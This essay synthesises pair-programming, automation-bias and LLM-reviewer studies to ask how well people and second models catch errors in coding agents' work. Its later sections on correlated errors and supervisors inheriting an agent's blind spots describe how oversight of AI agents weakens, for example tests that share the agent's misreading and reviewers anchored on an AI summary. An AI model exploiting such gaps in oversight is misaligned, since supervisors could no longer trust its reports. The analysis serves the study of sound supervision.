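*Managing Power Gaps as a Topic of Pair Programming Skill* (Ververs, Berger and Prechelt, 2025) describes a clear case of dropping out. A developer was showing a newcomer his company's calendar software, but the newcomer knew much more about Java, the language they were using. Within 20 minutes the newcomer was directing the work. After a colleague came over to explain something, the developer slid the keyboard across to the newcomer and said that the newcomer had kept up better.

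For a long stretch after that, the host mostly watched. He suggested names for new pieces of code but asked few questions about what they did. When the newcomer offered him the keyboard, he declined and said he was at the limits of his knowledge. About ten minutes later he declined again, saying he wanted to get fully back into the work first. He agreed to drive about five minutes later, when the remaining work had become repetitive. He began asking more questions, and the newcomer no longer made nearly all the decisions.

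The host started driving at the same time as the work became easier, so driving may have revived his attention, or he may have agreed to drive because he could follow again.

Dropping out is hard to observe because it consists mostly of things a person doesn't do, such as asking questions or challenging a proposal. Ververs and colleagues therefore look at who makes the decisions. They count a decision as shared if one partner would not have reached a similar conclusion in a similar time without the other's contributions. If one partner makes several decisions in a row alone, they suspect a "power gap", in which one partner feels less able to take part than the other. In their view, a large difference in knowledge can create such a gap even if the stronger partner is considerate, as the newcomer was when he kept offering the keyboard.

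### An objection that took 20 minutes to work

Some navigators follow the work closely and still fail to get an error fixed. *A Grounded Theory on the Teacher and Student Roles in Pair Programming* (Ververs, Lam and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 17 recorded sessions from five German companies. The study began with a session that went wrong, in which the driver was new to much of the technology and the navigator, who knew it well, acted as his teacher.

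The two were writing a test that compared a program's output with the values they expected. They could use a loose comparison, which treats the number 5 and the text "5" as equal, or a strict one, which does not. The navigator recommended the strict comparison, but the reason was hard to find in a long explanation that also covered the order of the items. Meanwhile, the driver scrolled through the editor's suggestions and changed the subject. He eventually chose the loose comparison.

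Roughly 20 minutes later, as the driver was about to save the work to the project's history, the navigator asked him to change one expected value from a number to text and run the test again. It passed when it should have failed. The driver then wrote the strict comparison with the navigator's help, and this time the test failed. The navigator pointed out that the new version would still pass if the program produced no output at all, and the driver fixed that too.

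This navigator was clearly reviewing the driver's work, but the faults he found concerned what the test would accept. Most of his comments would count as "detailed" or "program" in Bryant's scheme. Earlier in the session, the driver had spotted his own typing error, "Relivery" for "Delivery", without help. Perhaps drivers usually notice their own typos, and navigators are more useful for errors of logic. One session can't establish that, but it is consistent with Bryant's transcripts, which contain little talk about syntax.

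Ververs and colleagues believe that the driver rejected the strict comparison because he didn't know how to write it and didn't want to ask. He struggled with the code when he later had to write it, which supports the first part of their explanation. The second part relies on their reading of his mood. He had interrupted and ignored the navigator several times, and afterwards a researcher heard him complain about unsolicited lectures. He also admitted that many of the explanations had been useful.

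The researchers list several ways in which a teacher can fail:

- explaining what the student already knows
- explaining what the student doesn't want to hear
- explaining unclearly or incorrectly
- talking down to the student

Students can fail too, by giving no sign of whether they have understood. Clicking "approve" on a permission prompt has the same problem, because the agent receives the same answer whether the person understood the command, misunderstood it or did not read it.

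The navigator succeeded once he demonstrated the fault instead of explaining it. Supervisors could do the same by asking an agent to put a deliberate error into the code and run the tests. If the tests still pass, they don't protect against that error. In the lockout example, a developer could change the limit from five failures to seven and see whether any test fails. This takes little effort, and the developer doesn't need to have followed every step of the agent's work.

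### Supervising without talking or typing

The navigators who kept up talked with their partners almost constantly and expected to type at some point. Bryant's pairs spoke about one sentence every six seconds, with no significant difference between the roles. Most supervisors of agents have neither advantage. They write an instruction and then read or wait, and the studies of Reddit discussions and GitHub pull requests in the first section suggest that they seldom take over the code. *Collaboration in Pair Programming* (Plonka, Segal and colleagues, 2011) found that human pairs spend about a third of a session without using the computer, and supervisors of agents may not get these pauses either.

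Making supervisors talk or type would not necessarily make them attentive. People who understand the work find it easier to discuss and are more willing to take over, so talking and typing could result from paying attention. The host in the calendar session refused the keyboard because he had already lost track. But Evan's experience suggests that expecting to type has some effect of its own, since the equipment changed while his skill and the project stayed the same. An experiment on supervisors would have to randomly assign who expected to take over and who did not, then measure how many planted errors each group caught.

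The test for shared decisions is easier to apply to agents. When a supervisor approves an action unchanged, the agent does what it would have done anyway, so the decision was not shared by the standard of Ververs and colleagues. This is often harmless, since many small decisions in good human pairs consist of a proposal and an agreement, but it is a warning sign if a supervisor has approved everything for an hour. The decision in the lockout example was shared, because the agent would have built the faulty plan, which kept a separate count on each server, if the developer had not sent it back.

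Of the five reasons for disengagement, social pressure should matter least with an agent. A person can ask an agent a basic question without annoying a partner, and nobody else needs to know. In Chong and Hurlbutt's study, new employees asked for explanations freely, while more established programmers hesitated to hold up their partners. If embarrassment stops people from asking, supervisors of agents will probably ask more questions than human navigators do.

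The other reasons apply more directly to coding agents. When the agent does all the typing, that division of work leaves the supervisor little to do, and long stretches of easy work give the supervisor little reason to watch. A developer with a deadline may also be reluctant to stop an agent that seems to be making progress. If the agent knows much more than the supervisor, the supervisor could end up like the host, who made small suggestions about code he no longer understood.

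None of these studies measured the share of errors caught, so they don't show how many more an inattentive supervisor would miss. The effect of inattention probably depends on the kind of error. A person who has barely followed the session can still recognize a command that names the live database, because the evidence is in a single line. But they need to understand how the parts of the design fit together to see that four servers with separate counts would give an attacker 20 guesses. Pairs in Bryant's recordings talked more about blocks of code than about anything else on the scale, so a supervisor who doesn't have that conversation is most likely to miss design errors.

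## When two people miss the same error

A navigator who follows every line still contributes nothing if they miss exactly the errors the driver missed. The value of a second checker therefore depends on how much the errors each person misses overlap.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share p of all errors, and that their misses have correlation c. If c is 0, a miss by one person says nothing about whether the other will miss the same error. If c is 1, they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

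p² + c·p(1 − p)

If two people each miss an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation c, both miss it with probability p² + c·p(1 − p). The first term is the probability if they check independently. The second is the increase due to correlation, which is at most p(1 − p). With p = 0.3, both people miss 9% of errors when c = 0, 19.5% when c = 0.5, and 30% when c = 1. The correlation would be 0.5, for example, if the second checker copied the first one's verdict on a random half of the errors and judged the rest independently.

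The formula also gives the chance that the second person catches an error the first has missed, which is (1 − c)(1 − p). An independent second checker catches 70% of these errors, and a correlation of 0.5 halves that to 35%. To bring the joint miss rate back to 9% by paying closer attention, with c still at 0.5, each person would have to miss about 16% of errors instead of 30%.

Even strangers tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each person misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each person misses 50%. Each person then misses 30% overall. But two people who never meet will both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, which is a correlation of about 0.19. Calculations that assume independent misses, such as those in the first two sections, are therefore optimistic.

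Nominal pairs, whose members work separately, have this kind of overlap too. If real pairs do better or worse than nominal pairs, contact between the partners is probably the reason. Contact could reduce the overlap if one partner points out things the other wouldn't have looked at, or increase it if one persuades the other that a faulty line is fine.

### Pairs and their better members

A University of Texas at Arlington study, *Task Complexity And Effectiveness Of Pair Programming*, compared student pairs with nominal pairs on a simple and a complex programming task. On both tasks, the real pairs outperformed the weaker members of the nominal pairs but did only about as well as the better members. A later paper by Balijepally and colleagues, *Are Two Heads Better than One for Software Development?*, reached the same conclusion from the nominal-pair experiment mentioned in the second section.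 The two designs are so similar that the results may not be independent evidence.

Balijepally and colleagues looked for an "assembly bonus effect", in which a group does better than its best member would alone. They found none, and they note that research on small groups has generally had similar results.

A pair that only matches its better member should still outperform the average programmer. If programmers' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen people will on average score about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The meta-analysis by Hannay and colleagues put the quality advantage of pairs over soloists at 0.23 or 0.33 standard deviations, before any correction for missing studies. Having two people work separately and choosing the better program could therefore produce the whole advantage, provided that someone could tell which program was better. A researcher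 can do this easily with a marking scheme, but it is harder for a team with a deadline.

In the coffee machine experiment, by contrast, junior pairs succeeded on the complex version more often than separate work would predict. The juniors may have gained something from each other that the students did not. But that prediction is based on a few soloists from an earlier experiment. The students' results deserve more weight here because they come from a laboratory experiment designed for this comparison.

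Neither student experiment counted the errors that a partner caught. A nominal pair, meaning two people who work separately, has an advantage in checking code that it lacks in writing it, because two lists of defects are easy to merge and two programs are not. If one person misses 25% of the defects in a piece of code, the other misses 35%, and their misses are independent, their merged list will miss about 9%. A real pair that only matched its better member would miss 25%. The experiments' results on writing programs may not apply to reviewing them, but they are a reason to have two reviewers write down their findings separately before they talk.

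Confidence did not always match performance. In the later paper, pairs were more confident than the weaker members of nominal pairs and no more confident than the better members, which roughly matched their performance. In the Texas study, the best programmers in real pairs were more confident than the best soloists on the simpler task, although their solutions were no better. They were not more confident on the complex task. A partner may make people more confident in easy work without making the work more reliable.

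### Pair fatigue

Stuart Wray, drawing on his own experience as a developer, suggests that the longer two partners work together, the more they notice and miss the same things. People notice what they expect to see. Two programmers who have just started pairing have different knowledge and expectations, so one will spot things that the other misses. As they discuss the same code, they come to share the same assumptions about it, and eventually having a second person look at it adds almost nothing. Wray calls this "pair fatigue", and it's one reason some teams rotate partners.

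In a vigilance decrement, each person's miss rate p rises, but in Wray's account c can rise while p stays the same. If p remains at 0.3 and c rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over a day, the share of errors that both partners miss grows from 13% to 22%, even though neither has become less attentive. Switching partners would therefore help, but a coffee break would not help much.

There is very little direct evidence for this. Wray had noticed the effect in himself and others, and he also draws on psychological experiments in which people fail to see things they aren't looking for. In the best known, half of the viewers concentrating on one aspect of a video failed to notice a woman in a gorilla suit. Such experiments show that individuals have blind spots, but they don't show that two people's blind spots converge. To test for convergence, a researcher would have to separate the partners at the start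 and end of a day, give each the same unfamiliar code with planted errors, and compare which ones they missed. None of the experiments on pairs described so far did this.

The idea is still plausible. If two partners agree that an input can never be empty, probably neither will later check whether it is. But they may converge only on assumptions they have discussed. After a week of working together, they could still differ in how well they spot a security hole or a slow database query, because those skills take years to acquire.

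### Fewer defects in the code, more at delivery

A pair's code usually gets a further check when the team tests the whole system. The experiment by Vanhanen and Lassenius suggests that pairing can weaken that later check. Its five student teams had four members each, one from each quarter of a skill ranking, and each team spent 400 hours building the same multiplayer online casino. One of the three pair teams gave up consistent pairing halfway through because its members found it inefficient. The researchers dropped that team from the analysis, which left two pair teams and two solo teams.

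The researchers counted the defects that the teams themselves found after declaring a feature finished, and those that a researcher found after delivery using the same tests for every team:

| Team | Features | Defects found by the team | Defects found after delivery | Share found by the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair team 1 | 20 | 19 | 6 | 76% |
| Pair team 2 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Solo team 1 | 25 | 40 | 3 | 93% |
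| Solo team 2 | 27 | 21 | 1 | 95% |

The last column, calculated from the counts, is a rough catch rate for the teams' own testing. It is too high for all the teams, since some defects presumably escaped both the team and the researcher.

The evidence that pairs wrote cleaner code is very weak. When both columns of defects are added together, the pair teams had 8% fewer defects per feature than the solo teams. But the solo teams had both the highest figure (1.72) and the lowest (0.81).

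The difference at delivery is more consistent. Both pair teams delivered about 0.3 defects per feature, compared with 0.12 and 0.04 for the solo teams. But these averages come from 14 defects in total, and if pairing had no effect, both pair teams would still do worse than both solo teams one time in six by chance. Vanhanen and Lassenius found no statistically significant differences. The researcher who did the final testing also knew which teams had paired.

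Vanhanen and Lassenius think the pair teams were "probably" less careful in system testing because they relied on the checking they had done while pairing. They did not measure trust or care, and the teams spent similar amounts of time on system testing.

Alternatively, pairing may have already removed the easy defects before testing and left the hard ones. That would explain why the pair teams' testing caught a smaller share of defects, but not why those teams delivered more defects per feature. An extra check that removes some defects can't increase the number left at the end unless something else gets worse.

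Shared blind spots are a third possible explanation. In a pair team, two of the four members have worked on each feature, which leaves fewer people to test it who haven't worked on it. By the students' own ratings, an average of 1.8 people per pair team understood each part of the code well, compared with 1.4 per solo team. The gap is small, so shared blind spots probably contributed little. The pair teams had also lost a lot of time on their first few features, so they may have had less patience for testing by the end.

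The explanations call for different remedies. If a supervisor trusts an agent's work too much after watching it closely, it may help to always require a final test. If the supervisor has absorbed the agent's assumptions, they will bring the same blind spots to that test, so someone else should run it.

### Two people watching one automatic aid

In the experiments on programmers, both partners looked at the work itself, but a supervisor usually relies partly on a machine's reports of what it has done and whether anything is wrong. Psychologists studied a similar arrangement in aviation in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes a simple flight simulation in which students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a point on a map. An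 automatic aid announced these events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

In an experiment with 80 students, an aid that announced events made people much worse at noticing the ones it did not announce. There were six of these among 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, because it was usually right.

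Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two. The pilot handled the joystick and buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the displays and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid missed six events and gave six false instructions. On average, participants failed to respond to 1.85 of the missed events (errors of omission) and obeyed 3.25 of the false instructions (errors of commission). The second person had no significant effect on either number. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), concluded that crews and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

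A miss rate of 1.85 in six events is 31%. If a co-pilot had watched as well as a solo pilot and missed events independently of the other pilot, crews would have missed about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop from 1.85 to 0.6, but it could easily have failed to detect a drop of half an event.

The correlation between the two was not necessarily close to 1. The co-pilots may have been too busy with arithmetic to watch, or may have noticed an event and said nothing. They may also have relied on the pilot. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes when they worked in groups of three as when they worked alone. The remaining explanation is that the two people shared a blind spot because both waited for the same aid to signal a problem, so neither noticed the events it didn't signal.

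That last explanation would apply most directly to coding agents. Two developers who review an agent's work by reading the same summary would tend to miss whatever the summary leaves out, even if they know different things. The results for crews don't establish how strong this effect is, but the large difference between students with and without the aid makes it hard to dismiss.

Skitka also tested some simple remedies. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors of commission, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining in advance what kinds of mistakes people make with such aids reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. None of these measures reduced errors of omission. A prompt or warning can direct attention to a particular action, but there is nowhere to put one when the aid has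 not flagged the problem.

### Correlated errors among language models

A team can also ask a second AI model to review what an agent has written. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, concedes that a model family may fail to flag the weaknesses it tends to produce. A model from another developer may miss them too, since research on several kinds of task shows that different models often make the same mistakes.

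*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used as c in the formula. They matter for review because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to approve it. For this reason, when Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

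*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between two models' errors. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example deciding whether one sentence followed from the other or contradicted it. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and the models were wrong about 32% of the time on average. By the formula, two of them would both be wrong on about 19% of items, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

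Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of judges and c is the correlation. For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, so the panel, like the student pairs, did about as well as its best member.

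Choosing more varied models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation between errors was 0.36 to 0.39 for two versions of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and averaged 0.24 for different models. If each model misses 30% of errors, the lower correlation would reduce the share that both miss from about 17% to 14%.

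*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures need careful interpretation because the paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had a particular blind spot.

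These tasks are very different from finding bugs, and newer models have replaced most of the ones tested. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested something closer to code review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 of these in common, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54. A version of the formula for checkers with different miss rates gives a correlation of about 0.31.

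Two reviews by the same Claude model found 64 errors between them, 21 fewer than the mixed pair. The GPT model was also a better reviewer in this test, so the gap is weaker evidence for using different models. Song's three Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the second Claude review added less to the total partly because it found fewer errors overall. Two GPT reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The automatic scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because it compared keywords with Korean descriptions and many of the Claude reviews were in English.

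### A reviewer that rewrites the code

The ability of the reviewer mattered more than its family in an experiment by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running any code, and submitted either the draft or a corrected version. Comparing each draft with the reviewed version shows how many failing drafts the reviewer repaired and how many working ones it broke:

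| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT repaired almost two thirds of its own failures, so a model can catch at least some of its own mistakes. On Claude's ten failures, a reviewer from another company repaired no more than Claude did. Ten failures are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the usual argument for mixing models were right, the outside reviewer should have had a visible advantage. GPT also did more damage, breaking 13 of Claude's working solutions, while Claude broke three.

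Again, the pair did no better than its stronger member alone. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems, and GPT's drafts reviewed by Claude reached 89.7%. If the two models' failures had been independent, they would have solved about 98% of the problems between them. The real figure may have been lower, because both probably failed on the hardest problems. Reaching it would also have required recognizing which model's solution was right, and reading the code without running it was evidently not enough.

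Zietsman (2026) looked for errors that no reviewer could recognize from the code. Four reviewer models from three families each read five short functions five times. Every function broke a rule from a specialist field. One allowed a medical code for the external cause of an injury to appear as a patient's main diagnosis, which the official coding rules forbid. The models missed this in all 20 reviews. In another function, Zietsman had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini flagged the error every time, but all five of Claude's reviews described the swapped values as the correct rule.

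Written specifications with concrete examples caught all five bugs. Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison was unfair because whoever wrote the specifications already knew where the bugs were. The result still shows that adding more model reviewers, however different they are, won't supply a rule that is missing from every model's training data.

Apparent blind spots sometimes come from mistakes in the answer key. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, reports that unaudited simulation results made reviewers appear to have a blind spot they didn't have, and that artificially inserted bugs hid how often reviewers miss errors. Experiments with planted bugs, including those of Song and Zietsman, may therefore misrepresent how reviewers handle the errors that agents make naturally.

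### When a supervisor inherits the agent's blind spots

A supervisor who reads only the agent's test results is in much the same position as the co-pilot who waits for the aid. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the error arose. In the lockout example, the agent's code locked the account one failed login too late. If the agent had the right rule but made a slip in one comparison, a test written from the rule would check for a lock after the fifth failure, and it would fail. In that case, the supervisor can rely on the agent's own tests to a fair extent.

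But if the agent misread the requirement as "more than five failures", it will probably write a test that expects the lock after the sixth. The test will then pass because it contains the same mistake as the code. A supervisor who trusts that result will miss this error whenever the agent does, a correlation of 1, however experienced or alert the supervisor is.

The agent's explanation can reveal the misreading, but only if the supervisor has something independent to compare it with. If the agent writes that the account locks "when the user exceeds five attempts", a supervisor who remembers the requirement can see the problem in seconds. The developer in the example caught the separate counts on four servers in the same way, by comparing the agent's plan with what they knew about how the site runs. Someone who didn't know about the four servers would have found the plan reasonable, and a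 test on a single server would have passed.

Explanations help much less with slips, because they usually describe what the code should do. They don't help at all with issues the agent never considered. The lockout message revealed which e-mail addresses had accounts, and no test or summary would cover that unless the agent had already thought of it. This is like an event the aid doesn't flag, and the crew experiments suggest that a second person reading the same summary would add little.

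Zietsman also summarizes research in which test suites written by language models focused on the kinds of errors that models make and neglected those that people make. This is less of a concern when a model also wrote the code, because the tests then need to find the errors that models make. The greater risk is that a test's expected result is wrong.

A passing test is a separate check if its expected result came from the customer's requirement, a published rule or the output of a trusted older system. If the agent worked out the expected result from its own code, the test mostly confirms that the code does what it does. Tests written by another model fall somewhere in between. Correlations were 0.24 to 0.39 in the experiments on judges and about 0.31 in Song's, so a second model would still catch many errors, but fewer than its own catch rate suggests.

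Keeping the agent's reasoning from the reviewer at first might also help, but the evidence from models is not encouraging. In Song's experiment, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, compared with 27.1% for reviews within the original conversation, a difference that chance could explain. Song tested only models, and people may be easier or harder to influence. *RTLReviewBench* recommends treating a reviewing model's explanations as claims to verify. This is sensible, but telling Skitka's students to verify made little difference to how often they obeyed false instructions.

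Writing down a few expected results before looking at the agent's tests is more promising than resolving to be careful, because it gives the developer something specific to compare the tests with. For the lockout feature, three lines would be enough: four failed logins leave the account open, a fifth locks it, and a successful login resets the count to zero. Because the developer writes these first, the agent can't have influenced them. They would expose the off-by-one error and the missing reset, but not the message that reveals e-mail addresses, because the developer hadn't thought of that problem either.

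## Live pairing compared with later code review

A second person can check code while the author is still writing it, as the navigator does in pair programming, or review the finished change. Someone supervising a coding agent has the same choice. Most pairing experiments don't show which works better, because nobody else checked the solo programmers' work. A few researchers did give the solo programmers a reviewer.

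### Two experiments in Karlsruhe

In *Two controlled experiments concerning the comparison of pair programming to peer review*, Müller (2005) reports on 38 computer science students at the University of Karlsruhe. They worked on one problem in pairs. For the other, one student wrote the program alone and the same partner reviewed it, but neither knew who the other was. The two problems were finding the zeros of a cubic polynomial and solving a shuffled puzzle within a given number of moves.

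Solo programmers could compile their code but not run it before the review, while pairs could run theirs from the beginning. The reviewer spent about an hour marking errors on a printout, using a checklist. The printouts averaged 124 lines. Müller told reviewers to ignore design flaws and better solutions. The programmer then got the printout back and started testing.

When programmers said they were done, Müller ran 100 acceptance tests and made them fix the program until it passed at least 95. Earlier experiments had let people stop whenever they felt finished, so a group could look cheap simply because it stopped early. With a common standard, the costs are comparable. Müller also ran a much larger set of tests on each program, which gives the percentages below:

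| | Pairs | Solo with review |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed before the acceptance phase, polynomial | 49% | 49% |
| Tests passed before the acceptance phase, puzzle | 60% | 36% |
| Tests passed before the acceptance phase, both | 55% | 42% |
| Tests passed by the final program, both | 97% | 97% |
| Person-minutes in total, polynomial | 521 | 428 |
| Person-minutes in total, puzzle | 570 | 603 |
| Person-minutes in total, both | 547 | 512 |

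Pairs had more correct programs when they first thought they were finished, but only on the puzzle. They took 7% more working time than the reviewed soloists to reach the common standard. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results varied too much to support Müller's conclusion that the two methods are interchangeable in working time, since pairs could plausibly need anywhere from about 20% less to a third more.

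Müller's 2002 experiment had 20 students, who produced 27 programs, 10 from pairs and 17 from reviewed soloists. Vanhanen and Lassenius give 27 as the number of students, citing Müller (2004), *Are Reviews an Alternative to Pair Programming?*, which covers only that experiment. Another 18 students took part in 2003, for a total of 38. The combined analysis uses 19 programs from pairs and 23 from soloists. Müller excluded three programs from 2002 because the students might have picked up ideas from the program they reviewed.

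The reviews may not have caught much. Students in the 2002 experiment reported getting little feedback from them, and Müller suspects that they wrote more carefully because they knew someone would read their code. One student said he had tried to make his program easier to understand for this reason. If this extra care was the main benefit of review, it may not carry over to agents, which have no reputation to protect. Agents also usually run their code before a person reviews it, so the easiest errors will already be gone.

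### Pairs against formal inspection

Phongpaibul and Boehm (2006), in *An empirical comparison between pair development and software inspection in Thailand*, compared pairing with Fagan inspection, a formal kind of review with assigned roles and meetings. In a classroom experiment, the pair teams needed 24% less effort than the inspection teams and produced better software. In an industry experiment, the pairs needed about 4% more effort, but their software had about 40% fewer major defects.

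The classroom experiment had 95 students in 14 teams, according to Hannay and colleagues. Phongpaibul and Boehm (2007), in *A Replicate Empirical Comparison between Pair Development and Software Development with Inspection*, repeated it at the University of Southern California with 36 graduate students in nine teams. They wanted to find out whether Thai culture explained the earlier results, but couldn't because most of the students were from India, which they considered culturally similar. They do report that the experiment could be replicated. In their 2006 paper they describe one classroom experiment in Thailand, but in the 2007 paper they count two. Phongpaibul's doctoral dissertation, *Experimental and analytical comparison between pair development and software development with inspection* (2007), lists four across Thailand and the United States.

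Pairing appeared to save effort in these classrooms partly because inspection takes so much of it. Hannay and colleagues warn that the effort figures aren't comparable with those of other pairing experiments, where the soloists had no inspections to do. Müller's lighter reviews took only about 12% of the soloists' development time, and pairing saved no effort there.

The 40% reduction in major defects is the best evidence here for live pairing, but it comes from one experiment. It also doesn't show that partners caught more errors than inspectors did, since the pairs may have made fewer errors to begin with.

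### What a partner and a later reader can see

In the lockout example, a pairing partner could object to keeping separate counts on four servers as soon as the plan came up. A later reviewer would have to work out from the finished code where the count is kept and then remember how many servers there are. Müller's reviewers would not have been looking for that fault, because reviewing the design was not part of their job. His experiments therefore can't show how well later reviewers catch a wrong approach.

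The partner's advantage over a later reviewer depends on objecting to the plan at the start. A partner who has accepted the plan will probably not question it an hour later, while a reviewer who was absent never agreed to it.

A reviewer who wasn't there when the code was written may not know whether an odd line is a mistake or something the customer asked for. The programmer may also not understand the reviewer. In Karlsruhe, one programmer found the descriptions of the defects meaningless and couldn't ask what they meant because the review was anonymous. A supervisor can question the agent, but its answer may contain the assumption that caused the error.

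A reviewer can also know the problem well without having seen the programmer's work. In the 2002 experiment, both partners wrote their own solution before reviewing each other's. In 2003, only one partner wrote a program, and the other reviewed it without having solved the problem. Müller found no significant difference between the two years in the correctness of the reviewed programs or the total effort they took, but he had only 14 results from one year and nine from the other, so he could have missed a substantial difference.

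### How an AI-written review directs attention

Reviewers now often start from an AI model's comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect on 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines. The developers did 24 reviews without help and 24 starting from a review by GPT-4. For another 24, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted issue and told them an AI had written it.

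| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reported about 71%. They reported about 50%, so they added very little. People and models finding the same easy issues could partly explain the shortfall, but the line counts suggest that the AI review also changed where people looked. Developers who started from scratch commented on different parts of a program from one another, while those with an AI review stayed mostly with the lines it mentioned. Giving two reviewers the same AI review is therefore likely to make them miss more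 of the same issues.

The additional issues that developers reported with GPT-4's help were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two other developers gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that AI reviews did not help people find more high-severity issues, by which they mean the planted ones. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or inaccurate comments. Only 22% of those in the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs affected what the program did. One planted issue that GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

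The finding of no effect is also imprecise. The researchers' statistical model is consistent with GPT-4's help doing anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted issue. A developer who would normally find 50% of the issues might find anywhere from 33% to 67% with that help. Developers with GPT-4's help found as many planted issues as those without it, although *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes the experiment as showing that AI reviews are counterproductive.

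AI reviews did not save time either, even when they listed every planted issue. Developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they submit their own comments. The researchers did not test this, but it would at least prevent the AI from influencing where people look first. It would also let a team measure how much each reviewer contributes.

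### What review agents find and miss

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current agents find much more. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much. Yang, He and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people had discovered the other half later. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had an agent review that request without telling it that there was a bug.

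The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs and that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from the researchers' decision to take half of the bugs from successful human reviews, not from testing people. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught. The researchers say they came across similar numbers of caught and missed bugs while building the collection, but they couldn't include bugs that nobody has noticed yet, so reviewers' real catch rate could be well below 50%. The combined figure also assumes that people would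 have found the same bugs with an agent's comments in front of them, and the results from developers who worked with GPT-4's reviews give reason to doubt that.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The others could have been useful, trivial or wrong, and a person would have had to read them to find out.

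Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a change or bug affects detection while holding the others constant. The last column below converts their odds ratios into percentages for a bug that an agent would otherwise have a 60% chance of finding:

| Condition | Odds ratio | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The change is larger by one standard deviation (on a log scale) | 0.59 | 47% |
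| The pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 44% |
| The bug affects usability instead of function | 0.45 | 41% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 74% |
| The bug is visible in the changed lines alone | 2.62 | 80% |

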